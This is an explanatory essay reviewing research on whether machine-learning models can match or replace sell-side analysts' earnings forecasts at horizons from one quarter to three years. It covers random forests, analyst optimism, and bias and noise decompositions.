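# Whether machine learning can replace human financial analysts in long-horizon forecasting

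## What analysts forecast and what replacing them would mean

Financial analysts study companies, forecast their earnings and advise investors on which shares to buy or sell. Most specialise in one industry. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an investor guide from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, sorts analysts by employer. Sell-side analysts work for brokers and banks, which send the research to clients. Buy-side analysts work for mutual funds, hedge funds and other money managers, and advise only their own employer. Academics can download sell-side forecasts from commercial databases, so nearly all research on analysts is about the sell side.

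The brokers that employ sell-side analysts usually give their research away and recover the cost through trading commissions, and many also sell investment banking services to the companies their analysts cover. A favorable report helps both businesses, so a published forecast may be more optimistic than the analyst's private best guess.

Analysts most often forecast earnings per share (EPS), a company's profit divided by its number of shares. The consensus is the mean or median of all analysts' forecasts for one company and one period. *Noise in Expectations* (De Silva and Thesmar, 2021) uses the median of forecasts issued within 45 days of a company's annual results, so that everyone in the consensus has seen roughly the same news. Analysts also publish a target price, the price they expect the share to reach, usually within a year. Their long-term growth forecast is the yearly rate at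 which they expect earnings to grow over roughly the next three to five years, and they use it to set target prices and recommendations. According to *Managers’ Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings*, earlier research found that these growth forecasts were too optimistic and that shares with higher forecasts later earned lower returns.

The forecast horizon is the time from the date of a forecast to the end of the period it covers. A forecast made at the end of March 2026 for the calendar year 2028 has a horizon of 33 months. Researchers often score forecasts by the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. If two companies each earn $2.00 a share and the forecasts are $2.10 and $1.70, the errors are 10 and 30 cents, the squares are 0.01 and 0.09, and the MSE is 0.05. The larger error accounts for nine tenths of the MSE, so a forecaster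 who is usually close but occasionally far off scores badly.

Analysts forecast before they know the result, but a researcher can build a model using the very outcomes it is meant to predict. Any serious comparison therefore needs an out-of-sample test, which uses only outcomes that played no part in building the model. The comparison also depends on what data the model has. Some investors buy alternative data, meaning data from outside company accounts, such as card spending or satellite images, but academic tests rarely include it. *Earnings prediction using machine learning* (Peng, 2025), a survey of work from 2019 to 2024, found that most studies give their models little besides past financial statements.

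### Three meanings of "replace"

People who predict that machines will replace analysts may be making a claim about accuracy, tasks or jobs. The accuracy claim is that machine forecasts, unadjusted by humans, come closer to the outcome than analysts' forecasts do. The task claim is that software can do analysts' daily work. The jobs claim is that banks and funds will employ fewer analysts. A finding about one of these claims does not settle the others.

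A model that forecast EPS more accurately than analysts would not necessarily do most of their job, because clients seem to value other work more. *Analysts' Forecasts* (Bradshaw 2011), a review of four decades of research, examines the annual poll in which *Institutional Investor* magazine asks large investors what they value in sell-side analysts. Industry knowledge ranked first every year from 1998 to 2005, while earnings forecasts fell from fifth in 1998 to last in 2005. Bradshaw concedes that investors may take decent forecasts for granted, and the figures are two decades old. But the poll largely determines what analysts earn, and a later survey found something similar. Temple University's Fox School of Business, where one of the survey's researchers worked, reported that accurate forecasts and profitable recommendations have relatively little direct effect on analysts' pay.

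That survey, *Inside the Black Box of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, also asked 365 analysts where their forecasts come from. They rated private conversations with a company's management as more useful than their own primary research or the company's latest official filings. This matters for accuracy as well as tasks, because a model built on filings has no access to those conversations. Fewer than 3% of buy-side analysts find sell-side stock recommendations very useful, according to IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014), so they must want something else from the sell side.

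Automating analysts' tasks would not necessarily eliminate their jobs. A bank whose software builds the spreadsheets and drafts the notes could dismiss half its analysts, or it could ask the same people to cover twice as many companies. There are companies left to cover. Around 2008, about a quarter of listed US companies had no analyst forecast even for the following year. Job cuts also wouldn't show that machines forecast better. Trading commissions help pay for sell-side research, so a bank that earns less from trading may cut analysts even if their forecasts are better than any model's.

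Official job figures are a limited guide to employment in sell-side research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Analysts*, updated in August 2026, counts 377,200 financial and investment analysts in the United States in 2025 and projects 7% growth by 2035. Only 24% of them work in securities and related investment businesses. The rest work in consultancies, banks, insurers and company head offices, and many of those never forecast a company's EPS for investors. Sell-side research could therefore shrink a great deal with little effect on the total.

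### Why the distant years matter

In theory, a share is worth all the cash the company will ever produce for its owners, with later cash counting for less. Suppose a company will produce 100 next year, that this grows by 3% a year for ever, and that investors discount future cash at 8% a year. The value today is then

100 / (0.08 − 0.03) = 2,000.

Each year's cash is 3% larger than the last, but investors discount it by another 8%, so its present value falls slowly, to 1.03/1.08, or about 95.4%, of the previous year's.

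| Years | Present value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 181 | 9% |
| 3–5 | 241 | 12% |
| 6–10 | 333 | 17% |
| After year 10 | 1,245 | 62% |

The first two years account for 9% of the value and the first five for 21%. The split depends on the assumptions (at a discount rate of 12%, the years after the tenth account for 43%), but for any company that investors expect to last, a large part of the value comes from years beyond any published forecast.

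Next year's forecast can still matter. If next year's cash comes in at 90 and growth continues from that lower base, the value falls by 10%, to 1,800. If the company makes up the shortfall the year after, the value falls by less than half a per cent. A good short-term forecast is therefore useful mainly when the surprise lasts, and deciding whether it will last is itself a long-horizon judgment. Errors about growth change the value even more. With growth of 4% instead of 3%, the same company is worth 2,500 rather than 2,000.

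Analysts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly. Bradshaw's review cites a survey and a study of analysts' reports, both of which indicate that they rely little on present-value models. They mostly multiply near-term earnings by a ratio. If cash is treated as earnings in the example, the ratio is 20 at 3% growth and 25 at 4%. Two analysts can forecast the same earnings for next year and still be 25% apart on the value, because their different expectations for later years affect only the ratio.

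Tests of forecasting skill cover little of this horizon. De Silva and Thesmar stop at three years, which account for 13% of the value in the example. They wanted to test longer horizons, but too few analysts' forecasts exist that far ahead. Peng found that most machine-learning studies forecast only one year ahead.

### Analysts against simple rules

Researchers began comparing analysts with formulas long before machine learning. They wanted a stand-in for what investors expected a company to earn, and could use either analysts' forecasts or time-series rules, which calculate a forecast from the company's own past earnings. The simplest rule, the random walk, forecasts that this year's earnings per share will equal last year's.

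Early results were unfavorable to analysts. In 1968, Cragg and Malkiel found analysts' five-year growth forecasts no different from simple extrapolations. Opinion turned in analysts' favor in the 1970s. *The Superiority of Analyst Forecasts as Measures of Expectations* (Brown and Rozeff, 1978), an influential test, compared analysts with three time-series models on 50 companies from 1972 to 1975 and found the analysts more accurate. The forecasts were short-term, though, covering three to fifteen months according to Rozeff (1983). Fried and Givoly (1982) studied 424 companies and found that, about eight months before the end of the financial year, analysts missed by 16.4% of actual EPS on average, against 19.3% for the better of two rules and 20.3% for the random walk.

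The analysts' lead of three or four percentage points is small, given that they can look up the rule's forecast and add everything else they know, but many academics considered the matter settled. *Security Analyst Superiority Relative to Univariate Time-Series Models in Forecasting Quarterly Earnings* (Brown, Hagerman and colleagues, 1987) traced the lead to two sources. Analysts make better use of the information available on the day the rule produces its forecast, and they publish later, so they also have the news that arrives in between.

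If later news explains much of the analysts' lead, that lead should shrink as the horizon grows. Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2010) tested this in *A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings*, using US data from 1983 to 2008, with more than 53,000 company-years even at the longest horizon. For each month up to three years before a results announcement, they subtracted the consensus's absolute error from the random walk's and divided the difference by the share price, so a positive number means the analysts were closer.

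| Months before the announcement | Random walk repeats EPS from | Analysts' lead, % of share price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year earlier | 2.82 |
| 11 | 1 year earlier | 0.35 |
| 12 | 2 years earlier | 1.34 |
| 23 | 2 years earlier | −0.14 |
| 24 | 3 years earlier | 0.66 |
| 35 | 3 years earlier | −0.41 |

The jumps at months 12 and 24 come from the study's design. The random walk switches to an older year's earnings at those points, so the analysts have almost a year of extra news. Months 11, 23 and 35 are the fair comparisons because the random walk is then using a fresh annual figure. On a $50 share, the analysts' forecasts are about 18 cents closer than the random walk's at 11 months, 7 cents further off at 23 and 20 cents further off at 35. Even the analysts' large lead just before the announcement is mostly due to timing. When the researchers let the random walk use the latest four quarters,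 the analysts' largest lead at any horizon fell from 2.82% of the share price to 0.62%.

Analysts' errors come partly from optimism. The median consensus forecast was too high by 0.3% of the share price at 11 months and by 1.7% at 35 months. The random walk leaves out growth, so its median forecast was too low, by 0.5% and 1.1% at the same horizons. At 23 months, analysts were slightly more accurate than the random walk on companies that had been in the database for five years or more, but less accurate by 0.56% of the share price on newcomers.

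Few analysts publish an EPS forecast for the third year, so for the table above the researchers constructed one by growing the two-year forecast at the analysts' long-term growth rate. When they used explicit three-year forecasts instead, the analysts stayed ahead throughout, by 0.54% of the share price at 24 months and 0.20% at 35. Those forecasts probably cover larger and better-known companies, where analysts do best. Analysts therefore seem to have a small lead at three years when they publish a forecast, and none when it has to be derived from their growth rates.

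*A Re-Examination of Analysts' Superiority Over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2012), published two years after the draft, still finds that the random walk is more accurate at longer horizons and for smaller or younger companies. But it reverses the draft's finding that analysts did far better than the random walk when they forecast a fall in earnings. The published abstract includes these forecasts among the cases where the random walk is more accurate, so it would be unwise to rely on either result about them.

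The published paper also includes a third method, a naive extrapolation of the analysts' one-year forecast into years two and three. It was more accurate than both the random walk and the analysts' longer forecasts. The best long-range method in the study was therefore a mechanical rule that still needed an analyst's forecast as its starting point.

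## A random forest against the analyst consensus, 1986 to 2019

The naive extrapolation that beat both the random walk and analysts' longer forecasts used only one number, taken from analysts. In *Man versus Machine Learning*, van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) combined analysts' forecasts with dozens of other public facts using a random forest, a common machine-learning method. They compared the random forest's EPS forecasts with the analysts' for every month from January 1986 to December 2019, at five horizons from one quarter to two years. Each horizon has more than a million observations, one per company per month.

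### How a random forest forecasts earnings

A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts companies into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether last year's EPS was above 50 cents. Its forecast for a company is the average EPS that past companies in the same group went on to earn.

The algorithm finds the tests by trial. Suppose four past companies earned $0.00, $0.20, $1.00 and $1.20 a share. The best single forecast is their mean, $0.60, which gives an MSE of 0.26. If a test on the previous year's earnings separates the first two companies from the last two, the group means are $0.10 and $1.10 and the MSE falls to 0.01. The algorithm tries the available cut-offs on the available variables, keeps the one that lowers the MSE most, and repeats the search inside each new group.

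Van Binsbergen and colleagues give an example of a decision tree. It first tests whether a company's past EPS is above a cut-off slightly higher than the average. On that test alone, the 57% of companies below the cut-off would get a forecast of $0.06 and the 43% above it a forecast of $0.73. The tree then separates the companies with the very weakest past earnings from the rest of the lower group, but splits the upper group on share price. Past earnings can therefore matter a great deal for some companies and hardly at all for others. A simple linear formula cannot reproduce this because it gives each variable one fixed weight.

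A single tree with many tests fits its training data too well, because some of its groups reflect accidents in the sample that don't recur. The forest reduces this problem by averaging many trees. Each tree is grown on a random sample of the data, and at each split the algorithm can choose only from a random subset of the variables. The accidents then differ from tree to tree and largely cancel in the average, while the real patterns remain.

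Van Binsbergen and colleagues used 2,000 trees with up to seven levels of tests, so one tree can sort companies into at most 128 groups. Each tree used 1% of the training data, or roughly 370 company-months at the one-year horizon. The researchers chose the settings that forecast best in 1986 and did not change them afterward.

The inputs fall into three classes:

- Company data: the latest reported earnings, the share price and recent return, and 67 financial ratios such as the dividend yield and the profit margin.
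- Macroeconomic data: growth in consumption, GDP and industrial production, and the unemployment rate. These come from a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia database that keeps the figures available at the time, before later revisions.
- The analysts' own forecast for the same company and period.

The researchers trained the model on the most recent year of data for the quarterly and one-year forecasts, and on the most recent two years for the two-year forecasts. They retrained it each month and made forecasts using only information public on that date, so the test is out-of-sample except for the choice of settings in 1986.

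Because the training window is short, the forest can learn very little about how earnings respond to the economy. GDP growth is the same for every company in a given month, so a year of data contains at most a dozen or so different values of it. The forest also cannot forecast an EPS above the highest or below the lowest in its training data, because each forecast is an average of past outcomes.

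### Accuracy at each horizon

The random forest had a lower MSE than the analysts at every horizon. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published MSEs, and the last column shows how much analysts' forecasts exceeded actual EPS on average.

| Horizon | Machine MSE | Analysts' MSE | Reduction in MSE | Reduction in root MSE | Analysts' average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.076 | 0.081 | 6% | 3% | $0.028 |
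| Two quarters | 0.094 | 0.102 | 8% | 4% | $0.053 |
| Three quarters | 0.121 | 0.132 | 8% | 4% | $0.072 |
| One year | 0.670 | 0.686 | 2% | 1% | $0.154 |
| Two years | 1.897 | 2.009 | 6% | 3% | $0.384 |

The root mean squared error is the square root of the MSE, which turns squared dollars back into dollars. Taking the root roughly halves a small percentage gain, so a 6% reduction in MSE is about a 3% reduction in root MSE. At two years, the analysts' root MSE is $1.42 a share and the random forest's is $1.38, four cents lower. Actual EPS averaged $1.39, so both forecasters' typical errors were about as large as the earnings themselves.

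Two features of the test make these gains harder to interpret. The errors are in dollars per share, so companies with a high EPS, whose errors are usually larger in dollars, have more influence on the MSE. The main accuracy table reports a test of whether analysts' optimism differs from zero (it does, at every horizon), but no such test for the gap in MSE.

The random forest's gain over the analyst consensus doesn't grow steadily with the horizon and is smallest at one year. The quarterly and annual results can be compared only as percentages, because a year's earnings are about four times a quarter's and the gap in squared errors is larger still.

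### How much of the gain is optimism

Analysts overestimated earnings by an average of 2.8 cents one quarter ahead and 38.4 cents two years ahead. Their two-year forecasts averaged $1.77, while companies earned $1.39 on average. The random forest's average error was under half a cent at every horizon except one year, where it was 2.7 cents.

Average optimism is the easiest kind of error to remove. If two-year forecasts are 38.4 cents too high on average, subtracting 38.4 cents from each one lowers the MSE by the square of that amount, 0.147. That is more than the 0.112 gap between the analysts and the machine. With this deduction, the analysts' MSE would have been about 1.862, slightly better than the machine's 1.897. At one year, subtracting the average error lowers the MSE by 0.024, which also exceeds the gap of 0.016. Removing average optimism could therefore account for much of the machine's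 gain at the two annual horizons.

This check uses hindsight, because nobody in 1990 knew what analysts' average error over the next three decades would be. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that the error rose sharply during the internet bubble and again in the financial crisis. The machine had to estimate its correction from the latest year or two of data. An analyst who deducted only the average error known at the time would probably have done worse than the hindsight figure suggests.

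At shorter horizons optimism explains less. Its square is about 16% of the gap in MSE at one quarter and 47% at three quarters, so most of the machine's gain there must come from something else, such as identifying which companies' analysts are too optimistic. Some outside evidence suggests it can do this. Companies where analysts' forecasts exceeded the machine's by the most increased their share count by about 6 percentage points more per year than companies at the other end. Managers know more about their business than outsiders do, and selling new shares is attractive when investors expect too much. Shares in the same companies also later earned lower returns.

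Analysts' optimism also appears in newer data. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026), which uses analysts as a comparison case, finds it in annual EPS forecasts for US companies made up to 11 months before the results. In the same paper, shuffling errors at random among analysts left the spread of accuracy much the same. If few analysts are reliably better than their colleagues, a model can gain little by following the best ones and has to look for errors that analysts share.

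The machine's forecasts can be biased in some cases even if their average error is near zero. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) traces predictable errors in machine forecasts to regularization, which limits how strongly a model responds to its data so that it doesn't fit chance patterns. When the inputs are noisy measures of a company's condition, a regularized model can underreact to news at short horizons and overreact at longer ones.

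### Correcting analysts or replacing them

The analysts' forecast was among the most important inputs to the forest. Researchers measure an input's importance by adding up how much the MSE falls at every split that uses it. At both the one-quarter and one-year horizons, the analysts' forecast accounted for about 20% of the total, past earnings for 15% and the share price for 10%.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues conclude that analysts have information that is missing from the other public data. Their random forest uses the analysts' forecasts as an input, so with enough data and a suitable method it should be at least as accurate as the analysts, since it could simply repeat their forecasts. The comparison therefore shows how much a machine can improve on analysts' forecasts using other public data. It doesn't show that machines can replace analysts, because it doesn't test how the machine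 would do if analysts stopped publishing.

Cao and You (2024), in *Fundamental Analysis via Machine Learning*, come closer to testing whether a model can replace analysts, because theirs uses only financial statements. According to *ML forecasts trump analyst coverage over long horizons*, an article for institutional investors that quotes the paper, the model is as accurate as the analyst consensus at one year and significantly more accurate at longer horizons.

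In their 2021 draft, Cao and You took 28 items from company accounts, such as inventories, operating cash flow and income tax, and each item's change since the previous year. For each year from 1975 to 2019 they trained six kinds of model on the previous ten years and forecast the next year's earnings. The best forecast averaged a random forest, a neural network and gradient boosting, all of which allow for nonlinear patterns. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. The averaged forecast's mean absolute error was about 10% lower than the random walk's. Averaging older academic formulas in the same way reduced the error by less than 4%.

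Some of what the models found would be familiar to an accountant. Losses persist less than profits, so a company that lost $1 a share is unlikely to lose $1 again. The income tax charge was the second most important input after earnings, probably because taxable profit is another measure of how well a company did. The models also combined related items, such as the cost of goods sold and inventories. They beat the random walk by 15% for the fifth of companies with the most volatile profitability and by 4% for the fifth with the most stable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Earnings Forecasts*, a later study that also uses only financial statements, likewise found machine learning 11% better at one year than the best linear method.

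The new information in Cao and You's forecasts predicted errors in the consensus, so analysts evidently did not use everything in the financial statements available to them. Bradshaw and colleagues had already found the random walk more accurate than analysts at 23 months, and Cao and You's models beat the random walk by about 11% two years ahead, so the models' win over analysts at that horizon is roughly what one would expect. The tie at one year is more impressive, because analysts have an information advantage there from later news and talks with management.

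### Why most machine forecasts lose

In *Expectations Matter* (*Management Science*, 2026), Campbell, Ham, Lu and Wood tested whether earlier researchers had reached different verdicts on analysts and machines because they had built their models differently. They tried every combination of the choices those researchers had made when building earnings models, 3,024 models in all. Terry College of Business, where two of the four work, put the computing time at about five years. Of the machine forecasts, 80% failed to beat analysts.

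Ham's 2024 dissertation, *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning*, contains an earlier version of the study in full detail. Nearly 90% of the models in that version failed. The models forecast EPS for the next quarter and for the financial year after the current one, using data from 1990 to 2020. Ham calls the second a two-year forecast, as van Binsbergen and colleagues do, but he made those forecasts only 12 to 23 months before the results came out. Like Bradshaw and colleagues, he scores forecasts by the difference in absolute errors as a percentage of the share price, but here a positive score means the machine was closer than the analysts. A score of 0.1% means the machine was one cent closer on a $10 share. Ham multiplied the quarterly scores by four to annualize them.

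To see which choices mattered, Ham averaged the scores of all the models that shared a given choice.

| Choice | Better option | Worse option | Difference in average score, % of share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error the model minimizes in training | Absolute | Squared | 6.32 |
| Data for tuning the settings | In time order | Mixed across time | 1.47 |
| What the model forecasts | The analysts' error | EPS itself | 1.21 |
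| Analysts' forecasts as an input | Yes | No | 0.68 |
| Earnings divided by share price | Yes | No | 0.48 |
| Training period | Latest ten years | All past years | 0.27 |

The first choice matters most because a few companies have extreme earnings. A company that writes off a failed acquisition can lose many dollars a share in one year. With squared errors, a miss of $5.00 counts 2,500 times as much as a miss of 10 cents, so training shifts the forecasts for thousands of ordinary companies to reduce the error on a few unusual ones. With absolute errors, the same miss counts 50 times as much. The better option in each row stayed the same when Ham rescored the models with squared errors, a check on whether scoring by absolute errors favors models trained on them.

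Tuning means choosing settings, such as the depth of the trees, by checking which values forecast best on data held back from training. The usual procedure splits the data into random fifths and holds back each in turn. This works when observations are independent, but monthly earnings forecasts are not, because a March forecast and an April forecast for the same company concern the same eventual EPS. If one is in the training data and the other is held back, a model that has memorized the company's result will look accurate, and the researcher will choose settings that make the model too complex. Holding back only data from after the training period makes tuning resemble real forecasting.

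The third choice is to forecast the analysts' error and adjust their forecast by that amount. If the consensus is $2.00 and the model predicts that it is 6 cents too high, the final forecast is $1.94. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) uses a similar design with language models, which either forecast EPS directly or adjust the consensus. The next table gives Ham's scores for the two tree methods, each with its best settings.

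| Set-up | Random forest, next quarter | Gradient boosting, next quarter | Random forest, two years | Gradient boosting, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts EPS without analysts' forecasts | −2.63 | −1.13 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Forecasts EPS with analysts' forecasts | −2.37 | 0.09 | −0.45 | 0.54 |
| Forecasts the analysts' error | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

A random forest that forecast EPS directly was less accurate than analysts at both horizons, even with their forecasts among its inputs. Van Binsbergen and colleagues beat analysts with essentially the same set-up. The most likely reason for the forest's loss is that every forecast from a tree is a group average, so a forest can only approximate an analyst's forecast of $2.13. When analysts are usually within a few cents, this blurring loses more accuracy than the correction adds. A forest that forecasts the analysts' error avoids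 the problem because it leaves the $2.13 nearly unchanged when it finds nothing to correct.

The two studies also measure errors differently. Van Binsbergen and colleagues used squared dollar errors, which reward a model for avoiding very large misses, while Ham used absolute errors relative to the share price, which give more weight to the ordinary company. The random forest's win over analysts in the 1986–2019 test is therefore less secure, despite its million observations, because it may depend on how errors are measured.

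The top row of the table comes closest in the study to testing whether a model can replace analysts. Without analysts' forecasts as inputs, gradient boosting was much less accurate than analysts for the next quarter and slightly more accurate at two years, by about 10 cents on a $50 share. Cao and You's results fit this pattern, since their model matched analysts at one year and beat them after that. But Ham's model still used the share price, which reflects what analysts publish.

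A careful researcher's chance of failure would be lower than 80%, because the 3,024 models tested included many poor designs. Two thirds of them, for example, minimized some form of squared error. But the best model's lead is partly luck, because the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results of all 3,024. Ham partly addresses this problem by splitting the sample into three decades. The best models in each decade used gradient boosting and made the same top three choices from the table, so someone who had run the exercise in 2000 would have picked much the same design for the years that followed.

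### Small companies and a shrinking lead

Even the best model's lead was small among the largest fifth of companies, which make up 87% of total market value. It was 0.06% of the share price at both horizons, or about 3 cents on a $50 share. Among the smallest fifth, the two-year lead was 1.71%, or 86 cents on the same share.

Lu, one of the researchers, offered Terry College of Business an explanation. Perhaps 20 analysts cover a company like Starbucks, and they check their numbers against one another. A small company's only analyst has nobody to compare with, so personal biases survive into the consensus. The machine's lead was also larger for companies with several lines of business and for those with volatile share prices. In two-year forecasts, but not next-quarter ones, it was larger for companies that raised a lot of outside finance. Those companies pay investment banks, which fits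 sell-side analysts' incentive to be optimistic.

The best model's lead over analysts has narrowed. Over the whole period it was 0.20% of the share price for the next quarter and 0.60% at two years. In the decade to December 2020 it was roughly half that, at 0.105% and 0.33%, though still statistically significant. Ham's evidence suggests that analysts improved. Their lead over the random walk at two years rose from 0.52% of the share price in the first decade to 2.17% in the last, and they also improved relative to the gradient boosting model that had no access to their forecasts.

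Ham suspects that analysts have been using machine learning to remove their own errors, but concedes the evidence is circumstantial. The random forest also did worse relative to analysts around the ends of recessions, when analysts could look ahead but a model trained on past data could not. Adding the four macroeconomic variables that van Binsbergen and colleagues use made no noticeable difference.

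Analysts' forecasts have not become less useful to machine learning models as data and methods have improved. Ham measured how much accuracy a model gains when it gets these forecasts as an input. For gradient boosting, the gain was 1.2% of the share price for the next quarter and 0.3% at two years, and it rose slightly over the sample period. The gain was also larger for small companies, whose analysts make the biggest correctable errors, so a model would lose the most accuracy on those companies if their analysts stopped forecasting.

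## How accuracy changes from one year to five years ahead

Analysts' forecasts improved Ham's gradient boosting model far less when predicting two years ahead than when predicting the next quarter. Analysts may know less about distant years, or they may have useful information but still forecast badly. De Silva and Thesmar tried to distinguish between these explanations by running the same comparison at one, two and three years.

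De Silva and Thesmar studied US companies outside the financial sector that reported results between 1990 and 2020. Analysts and models both forecast just after a company published its annual results. The models used three years of company accounts and share data, but not analysts' forecasts. De Silva and Thesmar tried seven methods, from linear models that penalize large weights to a random forest, and trained each on a rolling five-year window.

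The table gives each forecaster's MSE as a percentage of average squared EPS. Perfect forecasts would score 0%, and forecasting zero for every company would score 100%.

| Horizon | Analysts | Random walk | Random forest | Random forest plus analysts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 11.0 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Two years | 36.7 | 34.9 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| Three years | 42.4 | 35.1 | 25.1 | 24.3 |

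Analysts' MSE is 29% lower than the random forest's at one year, 40% higher at two and 69% higher at three. All seven methods and the random walk beat analysts at the two longer horizons. Most of the change comes between the one-year and two-year horizons, where analysts' MSE more than triples and the random forest's rises by about two thirds.

The three-year row covers only the 10,831 company-years with forecasts that far ahead, compared with 47,542 at one year, and these are mostly from larger, older and more profitable companies. That probably explains why the random forest does slightly better at three years than at two.

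The random walk's greater accuracy at three years conflicts with Bradshaw and colleagues' finding that analysts' explicit three-year forecasts were slightly more accurate than it was at 35 months. The error measure may again explain the difference, because de Silva and Thesmar's squared errors penalize a few wildly optimistic forecasts far more than Bradshaw and colleagues' absolute errors do.

### Information, bias and noise

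De Silva and Thesmar explain the reversal by splitting a company's result and the analyst's forecast into parts. Actual EPS is the sum of three amounts:

EPS = x + z + e

Here x is the best forecast anyone could make from the model's data, z is what the analyst knows beyond that data, and e is the surprise that nobody could foresee. Some of z is soft information, such as an impression of the management team. The analyst's forecast is

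F = x + b + z + n

where b is bias, a predictable misuse of the public data, and n is noise.

The model forecasts x, so it misses z and e. The analyst knows z but adds b and n, and misses e as well. Because the parts are unrelated to one another, their products average out to zero over many companies and only the squares remain:

model MSE = mean of z² + mean of e²

analyst MSE = mean of b² + mean of n² + mean of e²

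The unforeseeable surprise adds the same amount to both. The information advantage is the mean of z², so subtracting one line from the other gives

analyst MSE = model MSE − information advantage + squared bias + noise.

In an invented example, four companies look identical in their accounts, so the model forecasts $2.00 for each.

| Company | Model's forecast | Analyst's forecast | Actual EPS | Model's squared error | Analyst's squared error |
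|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| B | 2.00 | 2.20 | 1.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| C | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| D | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The analyst's forecasts average $2.10 and the results average $2.00, so the bias is 10 cents and its square is 0.01. The forecasts differ from their average by 0.50, 0.10, −0.50 and −0.10, and the results differ from theirs by 0.70, −0.10, 0.10 and −0.70. Multiplying each forecast's deviation by the matching result's deviation and averaging the four products gives 0.09. This is the information advantage, because forecasts and results move together only to the extent that the analyst knows something the model doesn't. The forecasts' variance is 0.13, and subtracting the information advantage leaves 0.04 of noise. The formula then gives 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04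 = 0.21, which is the analyst's actual MSE.

Suppose that at a longer horizon the bias grows to 30 cents and the typical noise to 40 cents, while the model's MSE and the analyst's knowledge stay the same. The analyst's MSE rises to 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.41, so the model is more accurate. If the analyst's knowledge also shrinks from 30 cents to 10, the analyst's MSE rises to 0.49.

De Silva and Thesmar's 2021 working paper describes something like the first of these cases. The next table averages the paper's estimates over the seven methods, again as percentages of average squared EPS. The researchers first divided everything by the share price, so the parts don't add up to the gaps in the accuracy table.

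| Horizon | Information advantage (2021 estimate) | Squared bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Two years | 4.6 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Three years | 5.6 | 12.6 | 8.7 |

De Silva and Thesmar's finding about analysts' information changed between the working paper and the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2024. In the published version, they report that analysts' information advantage shrinks rapidly as the horizon lengthens, while bias and noise still rise strongly. The published result is the one to rely on, and it is also more plausible, because a conversation with management about current orders is much more useful for forecasting next year's earnings than earnings three years away.

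An appendix to the working paper contained a sign of the change. The paper's main estimates assume that analysts give their private knowledge the right weight. When the researchers relaxed that assumption, they found that analysts weighted private knowledge about correctly at one year but too heavily at longer horizons, and the information advantage then fell slightly as the horizon lengthened. The method also favors analysts by counting any public fact missing from the model's data, such as a news report, as their private information. A model with better data would therefore face a smaller information advantage.

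### Why distant forecasts go wrong

Most theories of forecasting have trouble explaining why noise in analysts' forecasts grows with the horizon. Suppose a company's earnings tend to return to a long-run average of $2.00 a share. An analyst with imprecise information about current business will make errors about next year's earnings. But if she and other analysts know the average, they will all forecast close to $2.00 for the distant years, so bias and noise should shrink as the horizon lengthens.

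De Silva and Thesmar propose a model in which forecasters take a weighted average of the best available forecast and a default, which is the company's current earnings plus a random error. They put more weight on the default when the best forecast is less reliable.

Suppose the company earned $3.00 this year and the best forecast for any later year is $2.00. An analyst whose default is $3.00, and who gives that default a 20% weight, will forecast $2.20 for next year. If the weight is 50% for the third year, the forecast is $2.50. If two analysts have defaults 40 cents apart, their forecasts differ by 8 cents at the 20% weight and 20 cents at the 50% weight, so noise rises along with bias.

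When fitted to the estimated bias and noise, this model reproduced both. It also predicted that analysts disagree more about distant years and that their forecasts are noisier for companies with volatile earnings. Neither pattern was used in the fitting, and both appear in the data at about the predicted size.

A weakness of the theory is that the researchers assume the weight on the default rises with difficulty and don't derive this from anything more basic. Incentives might produce a similar pattern. If clients and employers seldom check a three-year forecast, an analyst has little reason to work on it, and a sell-side analyst has some reason to make it flattering. Splitting the errors into bias and noise measures their size but can't identify their cause.

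### What analysts add to a model at each horizon

Removing bias and noise from analysts' forecasts requires a formula that pulls them toward the model's. In the four-company example, the first step is to subtract the 10-cent bias from the analyst's forecasts. The remaining difference between the analyst's and the model's forecasts has a variance of 0.13, of which 0.09 comes from the analyst's knowledge. The best combination therefore puts a 69% weight (0.09/0.13) on the analyst's forecast and the rest on the model's. Its MSE is 0.188, 11% lower than the analyst's. With the larger bias and noise of the longer horizon, the best weight on the analyst's forecast falls to 36%. The combined MSE is 0.218, which is 47% lower than the analyst's but only 13% lower than the model's.

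The real forecasts behave in much the same way. The working paper reports a reduction in analysts' MSE of about 10% at one year and about 33% at longer horizons. The random forest's reductions, calculated from the accuracy table, are 9%, 34% and 43% at one, two and three years. At the longer horizons, most of the gain comes from the model, since adding analysts' forecasts to the random forest lowers its MSE by 8% at two years and 3% at three, compared with 36% at one year.

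At three years, an investor who already has the model gains very little from the analysts' forecasts. Analysts may still know something about the third year despite the 3%, because their forecasts mix knowledge with noise. The formula can't separate the two in a single forecast, so it has to discount both.

Averaging more analysts' forecasts removes a smaller share of the noise at three years than at one. De Silva and Thesmar estimate that going from one analyst to an unlimited number would cut noise from 1.8% to 0.4% of average squared EPS at one year, and from 6.5% to 3.2% at three years. About half the three-year noise would remain because analysts make some of the same errors.

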